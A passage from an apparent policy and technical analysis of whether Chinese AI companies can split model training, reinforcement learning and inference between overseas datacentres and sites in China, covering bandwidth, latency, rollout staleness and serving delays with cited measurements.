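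Training a large model can take little computation if it processes few tokens, so total computation is a better measure of a run's scale than model size. Google's 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² operations. Training a trillion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 times as many. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models.

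Pluralis-8B had the longest delays of any well-documented run. In it, 330 machines on the public internet, most with consumer chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that the system is designed for round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. It processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised cluster of H100s, and the model's quality was only slightly worse than in a centralised reference run. The method hides the delay in a similar way to DiLoCo, by exchanging parameters rarely and in the background, but it also splits the model's layers between machines. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, so conditions were much harsher than on a leased line between two datacentres.

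Bandwidth and delay don't seem to prevent such runs from growing, but how much quality they lose is less certain. Researchers usually measure quality by validation loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports a loss of 2.802 for DiLoCo and 2.723 for a model that synchronised at every step. Synchronising at better-chosen moments lowered DiLoCo's loss to 2.784 with 27 percent fewer exchanges, which closed about a quarter of the gap.

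*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested small models trained with 1 to 128 copies that synchronised every 30 steps. Every low-communication method produced worse results as copies were added. At 178 million parameters and 128 copies, DiLoCo's loss was roughly 3.4, compared with 2.88 for ordinary training. A better way of merging the copies reduced this gap by 0.195. DiLoCo also handled many copies better as the models got larger.

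Results for larger models are more encouraging. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's performance improves predictably with model size, and that its benefits hold across different synchronisation intervals. In Google's 2026 tests of a 2-billion-parameter model, quality was about the same with two, four or eight learners and slightly worse with 16. A company linking one site in China to one abroad, with one learner at each site, would be at the favourable end of this range.

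Asynchronous training can also make a model worse, because updates from slow machines may be stale by the time they arrive. *GeoMesh* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that, for this reason, an earlier asynchronous method ended with 11.7 percent worse perplexity, another measure of prediction error, than synchronous DiLoCo after the same number of tokens. Google reported no such drop in quality, perhaps because its synchroniser waits briefly for slower learners and gives them less weight. The two results are hard to compare, though, because *GeoMesh* used a model of only 150 million parameters.

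Their experiment also suggests that specialists see bandwidth as a tighter constraint than delay. To imitate a network linking South Africa, Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway, they limited the bandwidth between machines in a single datacentre to 580–940 megabits per second. They didn't imitate the delay, because they considered the exchange of large updates over low-bandwidth links to be the bottleneck.

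Compressing the messages too far also harms the model. In Google's tests, sending 4 bits per parameter raised the validation loss by only 0.09 percent, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. Shin and colleagues made about 1 bit per parameter work by also sending the average size of the changes in each block of the model. If that works for large models, training a trillion-parameter model at Google's settings would need about 4 gigabits per second.

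### Nvidia chips abroad and Huawei chips at home

A Chinese company that splits a run across the border would probably have Nvidia chips on one side and Huawei's Ascend chips on the other. No published run appears to have combined the two in this way.

The closest precedent is from 2021, when Baidu trained a large language model both on Ascend clusters at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, and on its own GPU clusters. According to *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021), the Ascend chips performed well with a particular 16-bit number format but poorly on small calculations and on ones whose size kept changing, so the engineers had to divide the work differently. This shows that one model can run on both kinds of chip, but not that the two clusters ever worked on the same run at the same time.

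More recently, *ETH* (2026) combined variants of Huawei's Ascend 910B chip in one cluster and different Nvidia chips in another, but did not mix the two makers' chips. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) combined AMD and Nvidia chips in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, and reached up to 98 percent of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their main difficulty was moving data directly between chips that don't share communication software.

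DiLoCo largely avoids that difficulty. Each site can use its own software for the inner steps, and the sites only have to agree on the format of the fragments. The chips' speeds will still differ, but the company can compensate by putting more chips in the slower learners or by giving them fewer steps. Shin and colleagues divide the steps in a round in proportion to speed:

*h*ᵢ = *W* × *s*ᵢ ÷ Σ*s*

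where *W* is the total number of steps and *s*ᵢ is the speed of machine *i*. If the Nvidia site is three times as fast as the Huawei site and the round has 48 steps, it takes 36 of them and the Huawei site takes 12. Both then finish at about the same time.

Google tested eight learners running at unequal speeds, half on one generation of its TPU chips and half on another. The slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and Google added 10 percent random variation.

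| Quorum | Time spent on useful work | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| One learner, no extra wait | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One learner, with extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The brief wait for slower learners therefore preserved the quality of the model without leaving any chips idle. But TPUs all come from one company and run the same software, so the test provides little evidence about errors that arise when two makers' chips do the arithmetic differently. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, warn that mixing number formats can cause silent errors when a system combines gradients, and that these can make training diverge. Such an error might not show up in a short trial. Combining two makers' chips for the first time on a frontier model would be a considerable risk, but a company could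 test the combination cheaply by training a model with a few billion parameters.

### When pooling is worth it

*Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND study published in July 2026, makes the best case for distributed training. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) found that the technique adds no chips but could combine clusters that are individually too small for frontier work. They also expected it to make power easier to obtain, because utilities would rather supply several smaller sites than one very large one. They estimated Europe's operating capacity at the start of 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents, spread over many sites.

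China's overseas compute is much more concentrated. The Nusajaya campus in Johor alone had an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, nearly five times Europe's total at the start of the year. A company with enough of that campus's compute does not need to include a site in China in a training run.

Epoch AI similarly judged that training at the frontier's scale over the internet is technically feasible, but that the volunteers and small companies pursuing it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Frontier companies could gather enough, but Epoch AI expects them to build more efficient datacentres instead. A large Chinese lab is in the same position as these frontier companies, except that US export rules limit what it can build at home.

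Whether such a lab gains from pooling depends on the relative size of its sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight costs as much quality as reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each doubling costs the same, two sites lose a factor of about 1.145, and the gain from adding a second site is

gain = (1 + *f*) ÷ 1.145

where *f* is the second site's computing power as a fraction of the first's. The second site has to be at least 15 percent as powerful as the first, or the company would get a better model by leaving it out. The penalty may be smaller for very large models, since DiLoCo copes better as models grow.

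ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia would take about 58 days to train the trillion-parameter model in the reference case. Adding a domestic cluster half as powerful would give a gain of 1.31 and shorten the run to 44 days. But that would occupy the equivalent of 45,000 H100s in China for six weeks to finish the run two weeks sooner. Those chips could instead serve users or train another model. Pooling makes more sense if the domestic chips would otherwise be idle, or if the company has to finish a particular model before a competitor does.

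Companies whose overseas chips are spread over several medium-sized clusters, like those Tencent leases from Oracle, are stronger candidates for splitting a training run this way. They could link their overseas sites to each other, and would probably have Nvidia chips at all of them. A lab would have more reason to include its Chinese chips if its overseas leases shrank to clusters too small to train a frontier model by themselves.

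## Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments over several sites

Before a final training run, a lab's researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. Much of this work fits on one medium-sized cluster, even if that cluster is too small to train a frontier model.

### How much of the research budget goes to final runs

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what three developers spent on the final training runs for their released models. Two of the developers, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each needed, an assumed efficiency and a price of $1.50 to $3 per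 chip-hour.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Left for other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

MiniMax's share is the least certain because about 40 percent of its final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2 percent. The table shows spending, and chips stand idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so work other than final runs probably accounts for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

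At $2 an hour, the amounts in the last column would have bought the two Chinese companies about 150 million chip-hours. Corvino's estimate of demand, described in the first section, allowed 50 million chip-hours a year for such work in all of China. That figure looks too low, even if many of the rented hours went unused.

Small experiments are easy to spread over separate sites. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes 1,000 H100s about eight hours at 40 percent efficiency. A company with ten clusters of that size can run ten such experiments at once, and once the data is in place, it only has to send the program and the results between sites. Scattered leases like Tencent's are therefore more useful than they look when judged as a place for one giant run. But the last tests before a final run can be very large. Denain and Wu don't break the other spending down by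 size of job, so nobody outside these companies knows how much of it would fit in medium-sized clusters.

### Generating in one country and training in another

Even a single reinforcement learning job can run across distant sites. One group of chips, called the trainer, updates the model's parameters and sends each new version to a second group, which generates rollouts (the model's attempts at tasks). The text and scores of these rollouts then go back to the trainer.

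Generating rollouts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 106-billion-parameter model of the same name, using 44 servers to generate rollouts and 16 to train. Rollouts are independent of each other, so the machines generating them at different sites don't need to exchange data with one another.

This division of labour could work well for a Chinese company. It could train on faster chips in Malaysia and generate rollouts in China on Nvidia's H20s, which suit inference better than training. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a similar production setup, with Nvidia chips optimised for training in one datacentre and Nvidia chips optimised for inference in another. When user demand is low, the company could also generate rollouts on the chips that normally serve its users, as *ROSE* (2026) proposes.

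### Staleness

In the simplest arrangement, the trainer waits for a full batch of rollouts, and the generating machines then wait for the new parameters. Asynchronous systems let both sides work all the time. The price is that the model has usually changed by the time a rollout reaches the trainer. Staleness measures how much:

staleness = trainer's current version − version that generated the rollout

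If version 10 of the model generated a rollout and the trainer has reached version 12, the rollout's staleness is 2. The rollout reflects how the older version behaves, so it may be a poor guide to improving the current one.

Algorithms correct for this by giving each token a weight:

*w* = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that generated it

Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 20 percent and the current model gives it 30 percent. The token's weight is 1.5, because the current model is 1.5 times as likely to produce it.

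Very large weights make training erratic, so developers limit them. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that keeps every weight between 0.2 and 5. Senghaas and colleagues ignore any token whose weight falls outside the range from 0.5 to 5. If a token's probability has risen from 1 to 10 percent, its weight of 10 becomes 5 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

Developers also limit the age of rollouts. Motif 3's system allows rollouts to be one update out of date, while INTELLECT-3's discards a rollout if more than eight versions of the model have contributed to it. Several versions can contribute because the machines switch to new parameters in the middle of a rollout and continue generating it. Senghaas and colleagues found that each step took more than twice as long without this switching.

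Some methods tolerate little lag between generating data and training on it. One example, according to *Train High, Ship Low* (2026), is distillation, in which a model learns from another model's judgement of its own recent output.

Senghaas and colleagues found that training software and generation software can give the same token quite different probabilities, even with identical parameters, and that this mismatch can crash a run after several days. Their limits on the weights also guard against this. The mismatch would probably be worse if a company used Nvidia chips for one task and Huawei chips for the other.

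### What crosses the border in the reference case

The table assumes a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. It also assumes a batch the size of INTELLECT-3's, with 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, and that every attempt runs to the limit of 65,536 tokens.

| Load | Size | 10 Gbps | 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 1 TB | 800 s | 80 s |
| Changed parameters only (1%) | 25 GB | 20 s | 2 s |
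| Text of the rollouts | 1.1 GB | 0.9 s | 0.09 s |
| Routing records | 258 GB | 206 s | 21 s |

These times are short compared with the work done at each site. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a generation phase of 12,202 seconds, or 87 percent of a step, for Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model. If all the chips stopped and waited for the full set of parameters to cross the 10-gigabit line, each step would take about 6 percent longer. The 70-millisecond delay would add 0.0005 percent.

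Steps can be much shorter, however. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale*, a post by an American start-up that builds tools for distributed training, reports steps of under five minutes for the Chinese model GLM-5, although some rollouts take hours. When a rollout ends, its staleness is at least roughly

staleness ≈ (transfer time + rollout time) ÷ step time

unless the machines switch versions along the way. With a 30-minute rollout and 5-minute steps, the result is 6.0 if the transfer is instantaneous, 6.3 if it takes 80 seconds and 8.7 if it takes 800. Most of the staleness therefore comes from the length of the task. But a full transfer on the slower line lasts longer than two steps, so the generating machines would also miss most of the versions.

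Sending only the parameters that have changed solves this. The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of each parameter, while the generating machines typically use a 16-bit copy, which changes only if the difference exceeds about 1/256 of the parameter's value. For a parameter of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so it takes roughly 13 updates in the same direction to change the 16-bit copy. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of the 16-bit values stay the same from one step to the next. The small updates are not lost, because they accumulate in the trainer's copy until they are large enough to send.

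The 25 gigabytes in the table allow 1 byte for each changed value and about 1.5 bytes for its position. The 1 percent figure is an assumption, since most measurements are for 16-bit copies. Miahi and Belilovsky expect 8-bit copies to change even less often because they are coarser, but Jiang and colleagues had not yet validated their system with 8-bit copies.

Jiang and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, timed both approaches between two regions of Amazon's cloud. Sending a full trillion-parameter model at 16 bits took 87.5 minutes, and sending only the changes took 150 to 300 seconds. They assumed that 3 or 5 percent of the values changed, which is more than they had seen in real training. They timed transfers of an artificial model and did not test how well such a model would learn.

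The data coming back can be larger than the text. A sparse model uses only a few of its specialised parts, or experts, for each token, and the trainer may need to use exactly the same ones to keep training stable. With 60 layers, 8 experts used per layer and 2 bytes to record each one, this adds 960 bytes per token, compared with 4 for the text. Prime Intellect reports that this data can reach tens of gigabits per second in large deployments. A 10-gigabit line could still carry the batch in the table within one of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute steps, but would have difficulty if the steps were much shorter.

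Latency also adds up when a model that writes software runs commands on a separate machine and waits for each result. If that machine is across the border, a rollout with 200 commands spends 14 seconds on round trips. That delay hardly matters for a half-hour task, and a company can avoid it by putting both machines on the same side of the border.

### Runs over long distances

Prime Intellect carried out the best-known early run, *INTELLECT-2*, in 2025 (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). It trained a 32-billion-parameter model in one trusted cluster, while volunteers' machines around the world generated the rollouts. Sending out all 62 gigabytes of parameters took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. In the run with shorter answers, the volunteers needed another 22 minutes to produce enough verified rollouts, and the trainer took 22 minutes per step. These stages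 overlapped, so the training chips were rarely idle.

The rollouts were two steps old, and each step included eight parameter updates. The model still improved slightly, from 76.6 to 78.8 on the AIME 2024 mathematics test and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but it got a little worse at following instructions. In a preliminary trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training with rollouts up to four steps old worked as well as synchronous training.

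*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from training a 4-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with different limits on staleness.

| Maximum staleness | Parameters sent | Math500 score | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | changed only | 90.6 | 72.7 |
| 1 | all | 90.4 | 72.8 |
| 2 | all | 88.8 | 67.4 |
| 4 | all | 89.0 | 63.0 |

The two trials are hard to compare because Jaghouar and colleagues looked at rewards during training, while Ruan and colleagues tested the finished model on separate problems, where damage may be easier to see. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a 10-point drop is three questions. Ruan and colleagues have a reason to emphasise the harm, because their system limits staleness to one step. A cautious company would probably aim for one or two steps of staleness, which the reference case allows on either line if the steps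 are long enough.

The same experiments provide good evidence about the effect of distance. Ruan and colleagues trained in the United States and first put all four generating chips in Canada, then spread them over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. Throughput fell by 13.7 percent when they sent only changed parameters, and by 83 percent when they sent all of them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method cut each transfer from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes. Splitting the smaller transfer between parallel TCP connections shortened it from 4.7 to 2.9 seconds, as expected on a long route that loses packets.

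Composer 2 is the closest match to the reference case. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built it from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts. After every step, the trainer uploaded the changes to the model, "a handful of gigabytes", to ordinary cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them. The big datacentre hubs on either side of the Atlantic are farther apart than Beijing and Singapore, so a delay like the one between China and Malaysia evidently doesn't prevent reinforcement learning on a model of this size.

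Cursor's model scored 61.3 on the company's own programming benchmark, up from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Some of that gain came from extra training before the reinforcement learning began. Cursor didn't publish the staleness of its rollouts or train a comparison model at a single site, so its results can't rule out a small loss of quality.

Distributed generation has not become the norm. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to INTELLECT-2, in one cluster of 512 chips.

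Chinese labs have plenty of experience with asynchronous reinforcement learning. *RollArt* (2025), from a project that received funding from a joint laboratory of Alibaba and a Hong Kong university, reports training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for a week on 3,000 chips, with a limit on staleness. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that keeps several versions of the model generating at once, so that long rollouts can finish without holding up the rest. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, used it in training LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model of about 500 billion parameters, on thousands of chips. In tests, the system's throughput was up to 2.12 times that of synchronous training, without harming the model's learning.

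Neither is known to have crossed a border. But software that already tolerates rollouts from older versions of the model needs fairly modest changes to work over a long-distance connection, mainly a way to send updated parameters and recover from failed transfers.

### Synthetic data and evaluation

Generating synthetic data is easier still, because the model that generates the text stays fixed, so there is no staleness to correct. A company copies the model to a site once, runs it for days or weeks, and collects the results whenever convenient.

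The chips that generate training data can be only loosely connected to the chips that train on it. Before reinforcement learning, Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 on example answers totalling about 220 billion tokens, most of which came from public collections that other organisations had generated with a DeepSeek model. At 4 bytes per token, the set takes up 880 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in 12 minutes. By comparison, 1,000 chips each writing 1,000 tokens a second would need 61 hours to produce it. Volunteers can also generate such data. In July 2025 Prime Intellect released four million reasoning examples that contributors had generated together.

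Evaluation requires sending even less data back, since a site receives a checkpoint, runs the tests and returns the scores. Senghaas and colleagues tested INTELLECT-3 every 15 steps, or about every six hours. Sending the full trillion-parameter model in the reference case that often would occupy a 10-gigabit line for less than 4 percent of the time.

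## Answering users from machines abroad

A slow link does little harm to training as long as the chips stay busy. During inference, a user is often waiting for the answer, so even a short delay could matter. How much it matters depends on how long the rest of the process takes.

### The parts of the wait

When a user in Beijing sends a question to a model in Malaysia, the user's device may first have to open a connection, which takes one round trip for TCP and usually another to set up encryption. The question then travels to the datacentre, where it may wait in a queue until a chip is free. In the next stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and builds the KV cache, the stored results that let it continue the text without reprocessing it. In the last stage, called decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time.

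The total time is roughly

*T* = *n* × *R* + *Q* + *P* + *N* ÷ *v*

where *n* is the number of round trips, *R* is the round-trip time, *Q* is the time in the queue, *P* is the time to read the prompt, *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and *v* is the speed at which the model produces them. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, notes that prefill accounts for most of the time to first token when prompts are short and the system is quiet, but that the queue may take longer when it is busy.

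The first term, the round trip, is added only once per answer, however many tokens the answer contains, because the server streams them. It sends each token as soon as it is ready and produces the next without waiting for the user's device to confirm receipt. If tokens leave Malaysia every 20 milliseconds, they also reach Beijing every 20 milliseconds, each about 35 milliseconds after it was sent.

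If the first token takes one second and the model then writes 1,000 tokens at 50 per second, the answer takes 21 seconds. A round trip of 70 milliseconds adds 0.3 percent. A new connection needs three round trips, including the one for the question, which add 210 milliseconds, or 1 percent.

These assumptions are realistic for a model that answers without reasoning first. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, reported that one host's version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B produced its first token in under a second on 10,000-token prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* lists speeds of 37 to 65 tokens per second for the two models.

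Packet loss can make a streamed answer stutter, because the tokens behind a lost packet have to wait until the sender resends it. But people read only about 6 tokens per second, according to *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025). After one second of streaming at 50 tokens per second, the reader has about seven seconds of unread text, so a short pause does little harm.

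Bandwidth is not a constraint for text either. If each token takes up 200 bytes including overhead, a user receiving 50 tokens per second needs 80 kilobits per second. A 10-gigabit-per-second line could carry 125,000 such answers at once.

Opening the connection can be a bigger problem on the public internet. In the 17CE test described earlier, that step alone took a quarter of a second on average between China and Singapore. A company can avoid much of this delay by putting an ordinary server near its users to accept their connections and forward their questions over a private line that is already open.

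Moonshot appears to do something similar in America. ComputeSDK's *AI Gateway Benchmarks* timed requests to Kimi K3 from Northern Virginia, and opening a TCP connection to Moonshot's own service took 1.1 milliseconds. Light in fibre can't travel much more than 110 km and back in that time, so a machine in the area must have accepted the connection, though the model may have been running elsewhere. The first token still took about 3.1 seconds on a connection that was already open.

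The same tests included services that accept connections farther away. For one of them, ComputeSDK's *Kimi AI Gateway Benchmark* reports 85 milliseconds to set up the TCP connection and 86 to set up encryption, followed by 2.9 seconds until the first byte of the reply. Most of the wait was for the model, even with a new connection over a slightly longer route than in the reference case.

### How long Chinese models take to answer

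Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measures the time to the first answer token, including any time the model spends reasoning beforehand. Its tests mix prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens with longer tasks. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the tests run from a Google datacentre region in the central United States, and the measured times include network delay.

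The table shows late-2026 results for the developers' own services, from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek*, *Alibaba Cloud* and *Kimi* listings. The last column compares the reference case's round trip with each wait.

| Model and setting | Time to first answer token | 70 ms as a share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no reasoning | 0.92 s | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 2.08 s | 3.4% |
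| Qwen3.5 397B, no reasoning | 2.46 s | 2.8% |
| Kimi K3, low reasoning | 7 to 10 s | 0.7 to 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum reasoning | 42 s | 0.2% |
| Qwen4 Max | 148 s | 0.05% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 183 s | 0.04% |

Someone who asks Kimi K3.1 Pro a hard question waits three minutes for the answer to begin, and wouldn't notice another 70 milliseconds of network delay. With DeepSeek's small model on its fastest setting, that delay is a larger share of the wait, but still less than a tenth.

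The choice of host usually affects response time more than distance does. In mid-2026, the first answer token from DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning took 1.29 seconds to arrive from DeepSeek's own service, 1.30 from the American cloud CoreWeave and 4.52 from another host, GMI, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash (Non-reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The test machine was in the same country as CoreWeave's servers. DeepSeek serves its foreign users from China, so its answers probably had to cross the Pacific, which takes at least 150 milliseconds for a round trip.

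Results for larger models are similar. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Benchmarks* (2026), a vendor's compilation of Artificial Analysis data, shows that the first token of any kind took 1.72 to 3.11 seconds across eight hosts, with DeepSeek in the middle at 2.57 seconds. For Kimi K3 with low reasoning, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives 2.8 seconds for the fastest host, several seconds less than Moonshot's own service. Differences in hardware, software and load probably explain most of these gaps.

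Moonshot's service also failed to answer 5.6 percent of the test requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those failures include requests that hit rate limits or timed out, so a shortage of chips is a more likely cause than network distance. A company short of chips could answer its users faster by sending some requests to a distant site with idle ones.

### Uses that need a quick reply

Voice assistants have much less time to respond. In conversation, people usually answer each other within about 200 milliseconds, so an extra 70 milliseconds can make a reply feel slow. If a phone calls three overseas models in turn, to recognise speech, write a reply and speak it, the round trips take 210 milliseconds. Running all three models at the same site reduces this to 70. The model may still be the slowest part, since Alibaba's Qwen3 Omni, which can handle speech, took 1.15 seconds to start answering in Artificial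 Analysis' tests.

Code completion is sensitive to latency because a suggestion is useful only once the programmer has all of it, so streaming helps less. If a small model takes 100 milliseconds to produce its first token and another 100 to write 20 tokens, a 70-millisecond round trip makes the suggestion 35 percent slower. By then the programmer may have typed something else. A company would do better to run a small completion model in China and send only longer programming tasks abroad.

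Overseas datacentres are even less suited to controlling machines. A car travelling at 72 km per hour moves 1.4 metres during one round trip, and a robot that adjusts its movements every 10 milliseconds would miss seven adjustments. A broken connection would be more dangerous than the normal delay. Such machines need their fast control systems on board, though a distant model could still plan a delivery route.

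Network delay adds up for agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a company database, and waiting for each result before deciding what to do next. If the model runs in Malaysia and the tools are in China, 100 calls in a row add 7 seconds, or 21 if every call opens a new connection. Artificial Analysis estimates that DeepSeek's models take 6.7 to 21.6 minutes per task in its main set of tests, excluding the time the tools take to run. Seven seconds would lengthen such tasks by about 0.5 to 1.7 percent.

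Network latency slows an agent much more if it makes many quick calls with little thinking in between. If each cycle of thought and tool use takes 200 milliseconds, adding 70 milliseconds to each makes the task 35 percent longer. The agent can remove most of this delay by sending several calls at once, or by writing a program that makes all of them in China and returns one result.

An agent also repeatedly sends the model nearly the same text, with each new result added at the end. If the earlier text is still in a site's KV cache, the model only has to process the addition. *GORGO* (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-token prompt with 90 percent already cached, leaving 10,000 tokens to process. At the processing speed of the Moonshot model described below, the cache saves about five seconds, as long as 70 round trips across the border. A distant site that has the earlier text cached is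 therefore usually a better choice for the next request than a nearby site that doesn't.

### Splitting the model itself

In all these examples, the whole model runs on one side of the border. If a company splits a model between the two sides, data has to cross the border for every token the model produces.

With pipeline parallelism, the first half of a model's layers could run in China and the second half in Malaysia. The model can't start the next token until it has finished the current one, because each token depends on those before it. At 50 tokens per second, the calculation takes 20 milliseconds per token. A 70-millisecond round trip raises that to 90 milliseconds, or 11 tokens per second. An answer of 1,000 tokens then takes a minute and a half.

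That is still faster than most people read, and the chips can work on other users' answers while they wait. But to stay busy, the chips would need to keep several times as many conversations in memory, and a reasoning model would take far longer to reach its answer.

Tensor parallelism is as unworkable over this distance for inference as for training. A model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer needs 120 exchanges for each token. Even if both sites send their results at the same moment, each exchange takes the one-way delay of 35 milliseconds, for a total of 4.2 seconds per token. The 1,000-token answer would take 70 minutes.

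Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation in *PipeAxes* for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have 36 to 64 layers. Counting a full round trip of 30 milliseconds for every exchange, they found that the exchanges would add 2.2 to 3.8 seconds per token. By the same method, the 60-layer model would need 8.4 seconds per token in the reference case.

Guo and colleagues split models by layers and tested their system on links of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second with round trips of up to 30 milliseconds. Packet loss sharply slowed a single TCP connection. On a 250-megabit link with a 30-millisecond round trip, output fell from 189 tokens per second to 42 when 0.3 percent of packets were lost. They reduced the problem by compressing the data to about an eighth of its size and spreading it over several connections. The compression had little effect on quality, with one test score rising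 by 0.06 percentage points and another falling by 0.46.

A method called speculative decoding can reduce the number of round trips. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. According to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026), the number of tokens gained per pass is

1 + *p* × *K*

where *K* is the number of drafted tokens and *p* is the share that the large model accepts. If it accepts 60 percent of 10 drafted tokens, each pass yields 7 tokens. In the reference case, a pass of 90 milliseconds would then produce about 78 tokens per second, ignoring the time to write the drafts. But a single site could use the same method and would still be 4.5 times as fast.

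Splitting a model between distant sites adds relatively little delay if the computers are slow anyway. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with PETALS, a system that divides a model's layers between distant servers. For a 176-billion-parameter model, sending one token's data between two clusters took about 0.12 seconds, a small part of the total time. Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips don't have slow computers to justify a split. Moonshot runs a trillion-parameter model on a single group of eight chips, so the whole model easily fits at one site.

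### Reading prompts abroad and answering from China

A company can also divide the work by stage, with one site processing the prompt and another generating the answer. The KV cache then has to cross the border, but only once per request, and after that the second site can generate the answer without further data from the first.

Processing the prompt (prefill) takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating the answer (decode) depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory, so Nvidia's H20 is much better suited to decode. A Chinese company with H20s at home and stronger chips in Malaysia might therefore want to process long prompts in Malaysia and generate the answers in China.

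The obstacle has been the size of the cache. Guo and colleagues put it at 256 kilobytes per token for Qwen3-32B, so a 32,000-token prompt produces about 8.6 gigabytes. Sending that takes 275 seconds at 250 megabits per second, 7 seconds at 10 gigabits per second and 0.7 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. *Lynx* (2026) gives an example of 23.5 gigabytes, which takes about 2 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

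Newer models need much smaller caches. Attention relates each token to earlier ones, and in its ordinary form every layer stores information about every token. Hybrid models replace most of these layers with ones that keep a fixed-size summary or store information about only recent tokens. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University, reports measurements for an internal trillion-parameter hybrid model. The last two columns of the table apply the reference case's bandwidths to that model's caches.

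| Prompt length | KV cache | Time to read the prompt | Transfer at 10 Gbps | Transfer at 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.20 GB | 0.44 s | 0.16 s | 0.02 s |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.32 GB | 0.72 s | 0.26 s | 0.03 s |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.74 GB | 1.84 s | 0.59 s | 0.06 s |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.43 GB | 7.40 s | 1.94 s | 0.19 s |

Each transfer takes less time than processing the prompt, even on the smaller line. The site processing the prompt can also send each layer's cache as soon as it is ready, so most of the transfer can happen during processing. In the reference case, forwarding the question to Malaysia and bringing the cache back adds a single 70-millisecond round trip.

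According to *SmartGen* (2026), the site that reads the prompt can produce the first token itself, so a late cache delays the second token rather than the first. The paper proposes sending the most important parts of the cache first.

A busy cluster needs much more bandwidth than a single request, because many groups of chips produce caches at once. The Moonshot and Tsinghua researchers calculate the requirement as

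*B* = (*C* ÷ 8) × *S* ÷ *P*

where *C* is the number of chips reading prompts, in groups of eight, *S* is the average size of a cache and *P* is the time to read the average prompt. The next table uses their measurements for 32,000-token prompts on Nvidia H200s. The last column shows how many chips could keep a 100-gigabit line full.

| Model | Type | Data from eight chips | Chips per 100-Gbps line |
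|---|---|---|---|
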